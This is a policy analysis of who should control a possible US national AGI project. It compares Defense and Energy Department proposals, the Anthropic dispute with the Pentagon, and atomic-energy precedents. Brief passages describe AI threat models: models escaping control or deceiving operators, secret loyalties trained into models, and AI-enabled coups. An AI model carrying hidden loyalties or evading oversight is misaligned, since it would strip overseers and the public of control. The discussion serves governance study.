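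Aschenbrenner's argument about command supports civilian control in the older sense, in which elected civilians direct the armed forces. He relies on courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these would restrain an Energy Department project just as well. In his example, the project's leaders judge the safety of work they are under pressure to finish, as the Atomic Energy Commission did at Hanford. He was not confident that a government project would make such decisions well, and he wrote that hardly anyone had worked out how to organize one. He suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials, because Congress had known nothing about the Manhattan Project.

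The *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission came out in November 2024 with the approval of all 12 commissioners. Congress had created the commission to study the security effects of trade with China. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under this proposal, Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the Secretary of Defense to give AI-related goods a "DX rating." Suppliers must fill orders with that rating before any others.

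The commission's recommendation invokes the Manhattan Project, which the Army ran, but the Defense Secretary's role in the new project concerns the supply of equipment. A DX priority rating does not make a project military, since President Kennedy gave one to the civilian Apollo program in 1962. The recommendation does not specify which agency would sign the contracts, own the models or judge their safety. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) reported that the commission stressed partnerships with business but offered no specific investment strategies.

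The Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group concerned with technological competition with China, proposed an AGI project led by a general. Its January 2025 memo to the President, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, called for several ambitious programs to run in parallel, one of which would build a large AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area. The general would lead this project, and the President's "AI czar," a White House adviser, would oversee it. The memo compared this arrangement to Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines in 2020.

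The memo proposes using a base to get quick permits, military engineering and easy government access to the finished system. As with the Army's bomb plants, skill at construction would matter less once the data center was running. An officer chosen to build it on schedule would then be managing a trained AGI system, and the memo names nobody to decide whether that system is safe. The memo does call for strong cybersecurity and asks the National Security Council to prepare ways to attack AGI systems that other countries use against the United States. It leaves what it calls "The Nationalization Issue" for the government to clarify.

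### Energy Department control

Daniel Poneman, Deputy Secretary of Energy from 2009 to 2014, made a case for his former department in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* (2024). He rejected simply copying the Manhattan Project because most of the talent, intellectual property and money in AI is in the private sector. He wanted the department to partner with the AI companies, which would keep their models.

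Poneman argued that the department already had much of what such a partnership needs. Its 17 national laboratories had three of the world's fastest supercomputers, and their contractors had long experience with secret work. The Idaho laboratory was helping competing companies design reactors while keeping each company's information from the others, and Poneman thought the department could do the same for AI developers. The department also had expertise in electricity supply, which he saw as perhaps the tightest limit on AI. He cited projections that data centers would use 9 percent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 percent.

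Poneman cites nearly 80 years of protecting nuclear secrets as a point in the Energy Department's favor, but the Rudman panel condemned that record in 1999. He also wants Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, that would promote AI and limit its dangers. He does not say who would enforce it. If the Energy Department did, it would have the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated companies that it was also helping to succeed.

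Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would make the Department of Energy responsible for testing advanced AI systems. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up a program for evaluating any system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Evaluators would look for signs that a system might escape human control, deceive its operators, help a foreign adversary build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights if the department needed them. A company that refused could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

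The penalties are severe, but a developer would only have to take part in the tests, not pass them. The department would send the company a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but the company could then release the model anyway. The ban on release covers only access outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep using a dangerous model internally. The bill would not let the department stop a training run.

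Under the bill, the department might hold copies of the weights of several companies' best models while the companies still owned them. That would make the department an obvious target for spies, yet the bill has no rules for storing or returning the weights.

The department would also have to draft options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization," and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. If Congress then nationalized the companies and gave them to the Energy Department, the department would be testing its own models. LegisLetter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 2938*, lists no action after the Senate sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced.

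### Civilian-led projects

In April 2025, Chessen and Martell (2025) rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* and proposed the Apollo moon program as a better model. Matt Chessen had worked on technology policy at the State Department, and Craig Martell had been the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. Each program had cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today.

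Chessen and Martell expected AGI to be useful in most parts of the economy, so a country would gain more from applying it widely than from inventing it first. People would have to trust it before they used it. As an example, they pointed to nuclear power, which by their count had killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public support because people associated it with bombs and radiation. They also feared that a secret project would provoke a race with China that the United States might lose, because China builds power stations and other infrastructure quickly. Their program would therefore pay for education, safety research, energy and alternatives to current AI methods, along with diplomacy to avoid a dangerous race.

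Chessen and Martell make a good argument about the program's purpose but say little about control. They do not name an agency to run the program or a body to approve safety. Openness would also be harder for AGI than for a moon landing, because they want to protect expensive models from theft as "critical national assets." Civilian leadership would not settle how much to keep secret, as the Atomic Energy Commission's handling of human experiments and fallout showed. It did not make Apollo safe either. Congress gave NASA an outside safety panel only after a launch-pad fire killed three astronauts in 1967, and the panel could only advise.

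In a 2025 paper, Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but works out in detail how to make a centralized project safer. Congress would create a civilian-led Board of technical experts with binding powers. The project's staff would have to present a safety case to the Board before training a large model, after the main stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems, data or computing power. Each of these steps would need approval from a supermajority of the Board. Hastings-Woodhouse expects this to cause pauses, because nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for a much more advanced model.

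Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run briefly, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The President could order an immediate halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis, but the Board would make the final decision on restarting a run that staff had stopped over safety. A separate team would estimate the risk at each stage without being responsible for managing it, and internal auditors would look for failures in the safety work.

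The design has some weak points. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the Board to technical safety and leaves strategic uses of the model to others, but concedes that fear of falling behind a rival could affect how much risk the Board accepts. Qualified members might also be hard to find, because many of the best researchers could already be working for the project, and in a survey of 111 AI experts that she cites, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A President who could dismiss members freely could get around the Board's refusal by replacing them.

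She does not choose a department to run the project. She notes that the Defense Department's inspector general could oversee it if it were a defense contract. Her plan is mostly about who should oversee the project, since her Board could supervise either a Defense Department project or a civilian one.

Hastings-Woodhouse's historical precedent for civilian leadership is weaker than her proposed design. She cites the Interim Committee of 1945 as a case of civilian-led oversight, and says officials recognized that nuclear energy should not be under military control. The committee's members were civilians, and they planned a new agency outside the War Department. But their draft law became the May-Johnson bill, which supporters of civilian control fought to defeat.

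The mistake does little to weaken Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, because she acknowledges that the committee was only advisory and uses better models for the Board. She would have its members chosen much as the President chooses those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. She would model its powers on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can refuse a license.

| Proposal | Who would run the work | Who would own the models | Who would approve safety | Who could overrule |
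|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Joint venture of companies and government | Not settled | The project's own leaders | Not settled |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | A general | Left open | Not named | The AI czar and the President |
| Poneman | Companies, with Energy as a partner | Companies | Left to a future law | Left to a future law |
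| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Companies | Companies | Energy tests, but no approval needed | Congress, through a later law |
| Chessen and Martell | Civilians, agency not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Government, department not named | Not specified | Expert Board | President can order a halt |

Only Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would give someone outside the project's management the power to stop a model from being trained. Some of the gaps are understandable, since the U.S.-China commission's recommendation takes up less than a page and Aschenbrenner was mainly making a forecast. But a law would have to fill them, and people who agree on a "Manhattan Project for AI" may disagree sharply once it does.

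### The nationalization debate of 2026

In 2026 the argument turned to who should own the companies. That July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accused President Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for giving the federal government ownership stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. A minority shareholder cannot ordinarily decide what a company trains, take possession of its weights or stop a release, so such stakes give the government much less control than nationalization would. But a government that owned shares in an AI company would have a financial reason to be lenient if it had to regulate the company's safety. The Atomic Energy Commission owned no shares but had a similar conflict of interest, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

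In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued from the left for full public ownership, saying that a few very rich people should not own what he called a weapon of mass destruction. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so three days later he published *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), whose subtitle suggests giving the owners "$20 and bus fare."

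Ackerman and Aschenbrenner agree that private executives should not control such a powerful technology, and both compare it to a weapon of mass destruction. But Aschenbrenner wants the national security agencies to help, while Ackerman complains that the AI industry "is embedding itself within the Security State." Handing the companies to the Defense Department would end the private control Ackerman objects to, but it would presumably tie the industry more closely to the security agencies, which he also opposes.

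Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed government control altogether. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he wrote that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or even public ownership, in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth. He saw the calls to take over AI as the latest example.

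Supporters of private development can also cite the atomic record, since commercial nuclear power did not have a division between developer and overseer until the Atomic Energy Commission was broken up. Private AGI development under a separate regulator would have that division from the start, and it would not rely on a single project whose managers might all make the same mistake. Poneman's point about money and talent matters too, because the government would have to buy or seize what the companies have already built.

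The main objection to leaving AGI in private hands is that companies compete. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead. A single government project could apply one set of limits because it would have no American rivals, though it would still have foreign ones. But a law could also impose the same limits on every company while leaving them in private hands. The disagreement is partly about whether a regulator could understand the models and act quickly enough. Aschenbrenner doubts it could, and nobody has tested this on systems at the level of AGI.

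### The Genesis Mission and the position in December 2026

The United States had no national AGI project in early December 2026. The leading companies had not merged, though Aschenbrenner's forecast allowed up to two more years. Congress had not put any agency in charge of building AGI or created a board that could stop a training run.

The nearest thing to a national AGI project was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump began by executive order on November 24, 2025. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) says the program aims to double the productivity and impact of American research, and the White House set a target of ten years. The department leads the program under Darío Gil, its under secretary for science. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* describes it as an effort to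 bring AI into the department's own research and operations through a shared technology and data platform. The department's page *The Genesis Mission Platform* says this platform connects supercomputers, laboratory equipment and data in a single system for making discoveries.

The Genesis Mission grew quickly. In July 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reported that several agencies were contributing, including NASA and the Defense Department (Aerospace Corporation, *NASA, DOD and Others Join Energy Department-Led Genesis Mission*, 2026). By October the Energy Department had chosen 297 projects, and its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) described the work as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science." The same day, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis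 Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported contributions from Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

Genesis is a program for using AI in science, despite the talk of superintelligence. Companies donate tools and computing credits for researchers to use, but the department gains no ownership of their models and no say in what they train next. Gil therefore lacks the kind of power over these companies that the Atomic Energy Commission had over the firms that ran its plants.

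Genesis could still influence a later choice of developer. If a President or Congress wanted an AGI project, the Energy Department would already be working with the main AI companies and leading a program that includes the Defense Department. But the next President could easily end a program that rests on an executive order. In June Gil said Congress needed to write the mission into law and spend more on research, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

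Funding was still a problem in November. Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputed claims that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Gil had been asking Congress for more money for months.

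## The case for and against the Defense Department as AGI developer

The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted a general to build AGI but did not specify everything the Defense Department would control. In the fullest version of the idea, the department would sign the contracts, hold the model weights and decide when to start or stop a training run. Supporters mostly cite security and resources, while critics mostly worry about how the department would behave. Its conduct in 2025 and 2026, especially in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, provides some evidence on both sets of arguments.

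### Reasons to choose the department

The Defense Department is probably best equipped to keep a model's weights from foreign spies, because it includes the National Security Agency, which attacks foreign networks and protects the government's most secret ones. The department could also defend a data center against physical attack. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), the former Pentagon official Mark Beall called for plans to counter commando raids, hypersonic missiles and the assassination of leading AI researchers.

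But the department can guard a project without running it, as soldiers did at the Atomic Energy Commission's bomb storage sites. Beall himself wanted AI companies to follow a version of the security rules for defense contractors, and treated nationalization as an extraordinary measure. The department's own secrets have also leaked. Edward Snowden copied National Security Agency files in 2013 while working for a contractor, and a decade later an airman, Jack Teixeira, was found to have posted classified documents in an online chat group. Both had authorized access to secret systems, as many employees of an AGI project would.

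The department also has a large budget and experience in spending it. Its budget is approaching a trillion dollars a year, compared with about $50 billion for the Energy Department, and it can put a DX priority rating on its orders. A new civilian agency might need a year or two to learn how to buy on that scale. But Congress can give any agency the same money, and civilian projects can get a DX rating too.

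The department's plans do not point toward a large government project either. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a six-page memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, relies on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing and favors competition among small teams over central planning.

The Defense Department's experience with dangerous systems is a better argument for giving it the project. The armed forces have handled nuclear weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion, and the naval reactor program has an excellent safety record. But most of this experience is with finished machines whose designers could explain how they might fail. Sailors can rely on reactor procedures because engineers have worked out what happens when they aren't followed, and nobody can yet write such a procedure for training a model more capable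 than its trainers. The nearest equivalent to training such a model in the atomic program was weapons design, which civilian agencies have managed since 1947.

A clear chain of command would help prevent the kind of confusion over responsibility that investigators found after the SL-1 reactor accident. In a military project, one commander could order a halt, and Congress would know whom to hold responsible. But subordinates would have to carry out even the commander's bad decisions, unless the orders were illegal. Also, a civilian agency with a single administrator could have equally clear lines of responsibility.

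Finally, Congress already supervises the department. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees have staff with security clearances and write a defense authorization law every year, so they could regularly revise the terms of an AGI project. The fiscal 2026 law told the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast progress toward AGI, study what rival countries are doing, and propose how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern such systems. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

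The law does not tell the department to build AGI, and the steering committee cannot stop anyone from doing so. The committee's leaders help run the department, so they are poorly placed to check it from outside. The Armed Services Committees are independent, but they also have to oversee ships, aircraft, bases and pay. The former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw only atomic energy, and it still had trouble learning from the Defense Department what was happening to nuclear weapons in Europe.

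### The January 2026 strategy and the testing office

A department that exists to win wars has a strong reason to want powerful AI before its rivals get it, and this may lead it to accept too much risk. In the January strategy, under the heading "Speed Wins," Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment, which in military use can also mean how well a system follows a commander's intent.

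The rest of the memorandum gives instructions for acting on this preference. The department's AI office must report monthly on how fast its main projects are deploying AI, and should be able to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to rapid use, along with contracting and hiring. He told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law, and he wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war." The memorandum requires measures of speed, usage, military effect and model objectivity, but not counts of accidents or unintended model behavior, though its classified annex might require them.

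In the department's defense, the strategy concerns models that companies have already trained, tested and released. For a logistics assistant or a tool that summarizes reports, a month's delay could easily do more harm than an occasional wrong answer. The memorandum does not address what the department should do if it were training a system that might escape its control. Officers also have reasons of their own to want reliable AI, since a weapon that does not follow commands is useless or dangerous. Civilian officials have also hurried, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the Fermi reactor.

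Even so, the same officials would probably bring these habits to an AGI project, and the department has weakened the office best placed to resist them. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge, independently of the people developing weapons, whether those weapons work under realistic conditions. The director reports to both Congress and the Secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

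The armed services still test their own weapons, but they also want those weapons to succeed. A director with 45 staff who must judge major weapons of every kind could do little to examine an AGI system as well. Congress could reverse the cut. The law establishes the director's post, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot abolish it, but the cut shows that a Secretary can greatly shrink an independent check without changing the law.

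Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice when testing had failed. An AGI project would have to protect its weights, and managers could use the same classification rules to withhold an embarrassing test result. The danger is real, but it is a poor reason to prefer a civilian agency, because the Atomic Energy Commission, which was civilian, also used classification to withhold embarrassing records of its human experiments. Giving someone outside the project a legal right to see its test results and accident reports matters more than whether the agency is civilian or military.

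### Coercive power

The main difference between the Defense Department and a civilian developer is that the department already commands the country's armed forces. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research nonprofit Forethought, examines the danger of a coup. It notes that anyone seizing power has always needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do those people's work, a small group might not need their consent.

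The paper describes three ways this might happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Developers could train a model with a hidden loyalty, which would persist as the government used the model more widely or built later ones with it. A small group with sole access to the most capable systems could use them to plan a coup, persuade the public or break into military networks before anyone else could mount a defense.

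A Defense Department project would give one organization both sole access to the best AI and command of the armed forces. The department is also planning forces that need fewer people. Turse reported in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (2026) that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, to expand the use of drones and other robotic weapons. The department plans to establish the command by October 1, 2027, under a four-star officer, with its own budget and authority to buy equipment. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, told Turse that the command's purpose was to remove oversight that autonomous weapons badly need.

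That criticism may be too harsh, since Special Operations Command has long had its own buying authority and Congress still approves its funding. The new command would be an obvious user of whatever a Defense Department AGI project produced, though it is not an AGI project itself and cheap drones do not require AGI. Aschenbrenner's argument relies partly on generals refusing illegal orders, and that protection is weaker if their forces are largely machines.

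Giving AGI to a civilian agency would only partly solve this problem. More people would have to cooperate in any abuse, but the President controls civilian departments as well as the armed forces. A private company's executives could also build a secret loyalty into an AGI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose remedies that could apply to any developer, including auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several independent bodies access to the best models. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, which would be hard if the department's project were the only one allowed.

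### Researchers and rivals

A military project might also lose some of the people it needs. Clearance and citizenship rules would exclude many foreign-born researchers, and other researchers would not want to work on weapons. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested a contract to analyze drone footage, and the company let it expire. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, in its case against the department, according to Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

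The brief shows that they objected to how the department treated Anthropic, not that they would refuse all military work. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) uses contract records to describe a close relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The department could also leave the researchers on a company's payroll, much as the Army had the University of California run Los Alamos. It would probably still lose some talented people but keep enough to build a powerful model. The people most likely to leave might be those most worried about safety, which would matter more than how many left.

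The effect on other countries is harder to judge. Beall warned that governments might consider attacking first if they thought a rival's AGI would put them at a permanent disadvantage, and might corrupt the rival's training runs or kill its scientists. A project run by the Defense Department would look more like preparation for war than one run by a science agency. The atomic scientists made a similar argument in 1945. But Chinese leaders would presumably pay more attention to what the system could do than to which department owned it, and the Soviet Union did not stop its bomb program when civilians took over the American one. A civilian agency's main advantage may come later, if the United States and China agree on limits and need to let inspectors into each other's sites. Beall thought the United States should seek such a treaty while preparing to deter an attack.

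### The dispute with Anthropic

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, provides the fullest evidence of how the department treats a developer's safety limits. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

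That fall the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law was not enough. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier. The January strategy then required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days.

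Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the second would make the department rely on a company that the first would label a security risk.

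Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on the contract language. The department never used the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether a court would let it force a developer to remove safety terms.

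Officials and Amodei exchanged insults, but the department also had a serious argument. Elected leaders and their appointees, unlike a company, answer for military decisions. Michael said that Anthropic had suggested in December that officers could call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits, which would be unworkable in combat. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

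### Two conflicting rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two laws. The California court blocked the designation under one law that month. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war.

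| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law the department used | A procurement law that concerns sabotage by an "adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The department won, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | The department had enough support for finding a security risk |
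| What the department could still do | Choose another supplier | Exclude Claude from its systems, including contractors' work on them |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and its right to respond before being penalized. The Defense Department had first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the department installed it, or see how the department used it. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update, but the department tests each new model before using it.

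Lin also found that the department had broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company. The January strategy also made him responsible for setting up the Barrier Removal Board. This is worrying for an AGI project because the official responsible for acquiring the AI also judged how risky its developer was. The law also required the department to explain its decision to Congress. In his letters to the committees, Hegseth did not say what milder measures he had considered, and the committees did not ask for more information.

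The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for thinking that continued use of Claude posed a risk the 2018 law covers. The conflict comes partly from the laws' wording, since the 2018 law refers to sabotage by any person and does not require an adversary. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objected that the judges had relied on a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words showed that it had other threats in mind.

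On October 13 Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. On November 20 Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed similar decisions in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December the appeals ruling still stood, and the department could keep Claude out of its systems. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that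 the department had already planned to move all its classified AI work to other models by October.

### What a buyer can do to a developer's safety terms

Both sides agreed that the department could have bought from someone else. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out that the department invoked a rarely used law when it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement. The designation was much more costly to Anthropic than losing one customer. The company told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Other AI companies can see what a refusal might cost them, even though Anthropic won in one of the two courts.

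The department's power also had limits. It did not get Claude on its own terms, and it had to spend months replacing a model whose abilities Hegseth had called "exquisite." A developer with a product that good can refuse the department's terms if it is willing to lose the business. But Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude were only promises in a contract. Since the company could not see how the department used Claude, it would have had trouble discovering a violation even before the dispute began.

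If the department built AGI itself, this kind of dispute could not happen, because there would be no supplier to insist on limits, with the money and legal standing to sue when officials overrode them. A worried researcher could still resign, or complain to the inspector general or Congress. Much of what the public knows about the designation comes from records the government had to produce in court, and a disagreement inside a secret laboratory might leave no such record.

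The dispute is weaker evidence about how the department would handle the dangers of training. It concerned what the military could do with a finished model, and Anthropic's objections were partly about civil liberties. It does not show whether a general would stop a training run after an alarming test. The department might be more careful with a system if any failures would be the department's own fault, and another Secretary might have handled the dispute differently.

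The episode also does not show that a civilian agency would have resisted the President. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic within days of Trump's announcement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up to be independent, turned down a request to use Claude the next day.

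## What the atomic record implies for an AGI law

A law for AGI would start from different facts than the Atomic Energy Act did. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published on the website War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argued that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. She thought analysts had neglected three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the idea of AI development as a new Manhattan Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave the last idea official support in February 2025, when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

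*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and finds broad agreement on how the two technologies differ. AI is software, private companies lead its development, and it advances faster than nuclear technology did. Outsiders also find it harder to verify what an AI developer is doing, and no event like Hiroshima has produced a consensus on the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fits poorly, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Drafters of an AGI law can apply this by asking why an atomic arrangement worked or failed, and whether the same cause exists in AI.

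### How well the comparison fits

Congress could transfer the atomic plants to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 because the government already owned them, but private companies own today's leading AI models. The 1946 Act also took a small amount of private property, mostly patents and fissionable material. The Commission set the compensation, and an owner who thought the amount too low received half of it and could sue for more. If Congress applied that rule to AI companies, the courts could spend years deciding what an unfinished AGI was worth.

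Private money also puts pressure on anyone who might stop the work. Levin and Maas (2020) suggested in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that a Manhattan-style push for AGI would take something like $80 billion a year, which they thought only a few governments could afford. Companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) repeated a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Private ownership therefore weakens the precedent for a quick change of management. It also makes the lesson of the Fermi reactor more relevant, because each dollar the company spent there made a later refusal harder.

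Weights are also much easier to copy than bombs. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that fission requires rare materials and complex plants, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), governments can notice shipments of reactors, fuel and centrifuges fairly easily, but can do very little to stop an openly released model from spreading. The Commission could take back a bomb it had lent to the Air Force, but a developer that hands over a copy of its weights can never be sure of recovering every copy.

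Civilian custody is a weaker safeguard for model weights than it was for nuclear weapons. The military took about a decade to acquire most of the nuclear stockpile, and a President could have halted the transfers at any point. A single delivery might be enough to transfer a model's weights. But training a leading model still requires scarce equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries jointly control, but only one to three companies for many steps in the AI supply chain. The 1946 Act's controls on plants and materials are therefore a reasonable guide for the period before a model exists.

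AGI would also have far more civilian uses than atomic energy had in 1946. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that companies profit from making their models widely available. It adds that AI's strategic value grows continuously, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or does not. There may be no equivalent of the Trinity test to mark when Congress should take control. A government monopoly on every useful model would be hard to justify, and a rule as broad as Restricted Data could make much ordinary AI research secret.

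An article in The National Interest (2025) argues for the 1954 revision of the Act, which let private companies into the industry under a single federal regulator, and credits it with keeping nuclear development safe. The 1954 law suits a private industry better than the 1946 one. But the regulator also promoted the industry it licensed, and that conflict of interest is a reason to copy only the licensing and leave promotion to another agency.

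For safety, the most important difference between the bomb and AGI is when the danger begins. A finished bomb threatened the public mainly if someone used it or had an accident with it. An AGI system might be dangerous before its release. Besides escape during training, Hastings-Woodhouse lists the theft of an internal model, misuse by its developers, and a model accelerating AI research until people can no longer monitor it. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies (ARI, 2026) cited recent incidents of models escaping human oversight and asked for more examination of models before internal as well as external use.

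An AGI system is more like a reactor than a bomb in that a law that left the developer alone until it delivered a finished product would come too late. The better precedent is the written hazards report that reactor designers had to submit in the 1950s, together with a reviewer who does not run the reactor. Congress took decades to give commercial reactors and the weapons plants separate overseers, and AI is probably moving too fast to wait that long.

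### The six powers in an AGI law

In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A domestic law would have to assign each of the six powers that make up control.

In 1946 Congress gave the Commission title to all fissionable material "now or hereafter produced" in the United States. An AGI law would need to be similarly broad, because owning the original weights might not settle who owns a modified copy, or a new model that someone trained on the original's answers. A company could train and maintain a model that the government owned, much as contractors run the national laboratories under federal supervision. Poneman traces these laboratories back to the wartime arrangements with companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide.

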